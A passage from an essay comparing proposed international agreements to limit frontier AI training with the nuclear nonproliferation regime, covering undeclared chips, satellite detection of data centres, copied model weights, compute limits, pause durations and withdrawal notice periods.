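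American policy has also been unsteady. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusing certain chip exports to China with case-by-case review. Ten months later the government tightened the rules on remote access. A government can adjust its own controls faster than a treaty's members can reach agreement, but other countries have little reason to make concessions in return for terms that may change within a year.

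### Finding chips that nobody has declared

Before 1991, inspectors in Iraq checked declared nuclear material and missed what Iraq had not declared. An AI agreement would face the same problem from its first day, because millions of chips are already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten start from an estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but have identified data centres that house only 15 percent of the total. A more thorough search would probably find the owners of many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million might still be unaccounted for, enough to fill a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each.

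Satellite images can usually reveal a site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, which draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment. In one test, a computer program that examined such images found every data centre above that size but missed all four smaller ones, a very small sample. Intelligence agencies may detect more, but a government could also make its chips harder to find, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

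Whether a small hidden site matters depends on where the agreement sets its limit. Proposals usually limit the total number of operations in a training run, and the strictest limits in four of them range from 10^24 to 10^27, a thousandfold difference. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, of which a training run typically uses perhaps 40 percent:

time needed = limit ÷ (number of chips × 10^15 × 0.4)

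| Size of hidden site | What an outsider could see | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^25 | Time to reach 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | Large cooling plant, unusual for the size of the building | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 H100s | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 100 H100s | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |

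If an agreement limited training runs to 10^27 operations, satellites would probably reveal a cheat's data centre years before the training run finished. If the limit were 10^24, a cheat could break the agreement in a month at a site that looks like any other commercial building. A cheat could also divide the work among several sites. The IAEA faced a similar trade-off between safety and cost over its significant quantity. But better training methods steadily reduce the computing needed for a given ability, so an AI agreement would have to keep lowering its limit towards the level at which inspection fails.

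### Copying a model

If someone steals 8 kg of plutonium, the owner has 8 kg less, and the accounts should show the loss. Such accounting would not reveal the theft of an AI model's weights, because a thief who copies them leaves the originals in place. The closest nuclear parallel is the centrifuge designs that Khan took from the Netherlands. Even with these designs, Pakistan's engineers needed years to make the machines work, and Libya never managed it. A copied set of weights, by contrast, is a finished product that needs only chips to run.

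Many developers publish their models' weights, which helps researchers and small companies study and adapt the models. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once its weights are public, and that export controls can then work only at certain chokepoints. Under proposals to discourage withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, departing states would have had to return imported equipment, but published weights can't meaningfully be returned. An agreement that protected only the weights would also not cover distillation, in which a competitor reproduces some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, without obtaining the weights.

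The United States briefly planned to control weights as well as chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) controlled exports of the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. Four months later the government announced it would not enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the control. Chips are easier to control, and limiting them also limits how many copies of a model someone can run. But if a dangerous model needed only a few chips, controlling chips would do little to contain it.

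*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) would go further and protect the training data and algorithms that AI developers use. It cites the "born secret" doctrine in the American Atomic Energy Act of 1954, under which information on the design of nuclear weapons is classified as soon as someone produces it. But the government soon declassified thousands of nuclear reports, and North Korea later built a reactor based on a published British design. Soviet spies had also learned much about the first American bomb while the project was at its most secret. Secrecy would probably delay the spread of AI methods, but companies that compete for customers and staff are likely to find it harder to maintain than a wartime laboratory did.

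### Private companies and the forbidden use

Governments ran the first nuclear programmes and still license every reactor, while private companies develop the most advanced AI. The Khan network showed the weakness of a treaty that binds only governments. In Daley's agreement, laboratories, data centre operators and chip makers would have to produce most of the evidence, and each has secrets to protect. But only a few such companies are at the frontier, and governments can reach them through licences and contracts. The American rule on remote access already requires data centre operators to identify their customers.

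Drawing a clear line between permitted and forbidden use is harder for AI than for nuclear technology. A nuclear bomb is a distinct object with no use in a power station, but a dangerous AI model may be the same model that writes software and answers customers' questions. A limit on training operations gives inspectors something definite to check, though it measures danger only indirectly. A model may also perform better with more computing power while it works on a problem, as Daley notes, and a limit on training would not cover that.

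Iran's 2015 nuclear deal suggests that an imperfect limit can still be useful. The deal set aside the argument over Article IV and limited enrichment to 3.67 percent. Uranium does not suddenly become dangerous just above that level, but inspectors could measure enrichment, and everyone knew when Iran had exceeded the limit. A limit on AI training runs could be useful in the same way if the parties were willing to revise it.

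### Speed, and leaving an agreement

The nuclear system developed slowly and usually in response to failure, as the Additional Protocol did after Iraq. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, find that methods of detecting nuclear weapons programmes have generally improved in bursts after crises. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the nuclear system took decades to build and still has significant gaps, while the growth of AI creates pressure to move faster.

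Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train leading models grew 1.5-billion-fold in 14 years, or about 4.5-fold a year. A fixed limit on computing power would quickly become obsolete, so they suggest that an expert panel revise it regularly. The nuclear record supports this, since the IAEA's Board and the exporters could change their own rules much more easily than members could change the treaty.

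*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to estimate how long two rival countries could sustain a pause in AI development. Cooperation lasts as long as the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than either country gains from the pause. As computing power grows, a country that cheats can reach the paused frontier sooner, and its rival has less time to respond. In Gan's main example, the pause lasts 18.9 months. It lasts 25.5 months if both countries also do the same amount of verified safety research, and 31.8 months if monitoring also costs half as much. The figures depend on Gan's assumptions, but a pause would need either growing inspection powers or limits on the supply of new chips.

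The process for leaving would also have to work faster than the treaty's procedures have in practice. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice, one month more than Article X requires, because the fastest any large AI data centre has been built so far is about four months. This would give the other members time to respond if a country outside the agreement started catching up. Finke also proposes that the limits last for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing them.

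A notice period is useful only if someone acts during it. The Security Council was slow to respond when North Korea left the treaty. The IAEA worked quickly on North Korea's false declaration of 1992, but it still took eleven months to make a formal finding of non-compliance. Finke estimates that the United States leads China in AI by about seven months, so an AI inspectorate that worked at the IAEA's speed could report a violation after the violator had caught up. Daley therefore wants monitoring during the training run and penalties that the parties have agreed in advance.

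### Whether the analogy misleads

The strongest objection to the nuclear analogy is that nearly every government and thousands of companies want advanced AI, while most countries never tried to build a bomb. The great powers could concentrate on the few that did. The treaty could also offer nuclear electricity in exchange for giving up weapons, but with AI the benefit and the danger may come from the same model. These differences would make a system that relies on most members complying willingly much harder to run for AI.

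The treaty also mainly restrained countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons. If the main danger of AI comes from the most advanced models, an agreement has to restrain the leading developers as well as stop the technology from spreading. The limits that the United States and the Soviet Union placed on their own arsenals are better precedents for this, although the last of those limits has now lapsed.

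Defenders of the analogy can reply that no other technology has such a long record of governments trying to cheat inspectors and sometimes getting caught. Rules for aircraft safety or finance give less guidance about a state determined to deceive. Hatz cites a study by Mauricio Baker, who compared AI with nuclear arms control and judged that AI's verification problems could become manageable if governments focused on chips and prepared verification methods in advance. The nuclear cases also show what an AI agreement should settle before anyone signs it, including how to search for undeclared sites and what happens to a member that leaves.

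The nuclear analogy is more useful for planning against cheating than for predicting whether governments will agree. The Chemical Weapons Convention may be a closer precedent for inspecting private industry. Many ordinary businesses use chemistry, as they increasingly use AI, yet 193 countries have accepted inspections by an organisation modelled on the IAEA. The chemical inspectors have had the same trouble with enforcement as the IAEA. Syria used chemical weapons while it was a member, and Wasil and colleagues report that the other members responded by suspending some of its rights.
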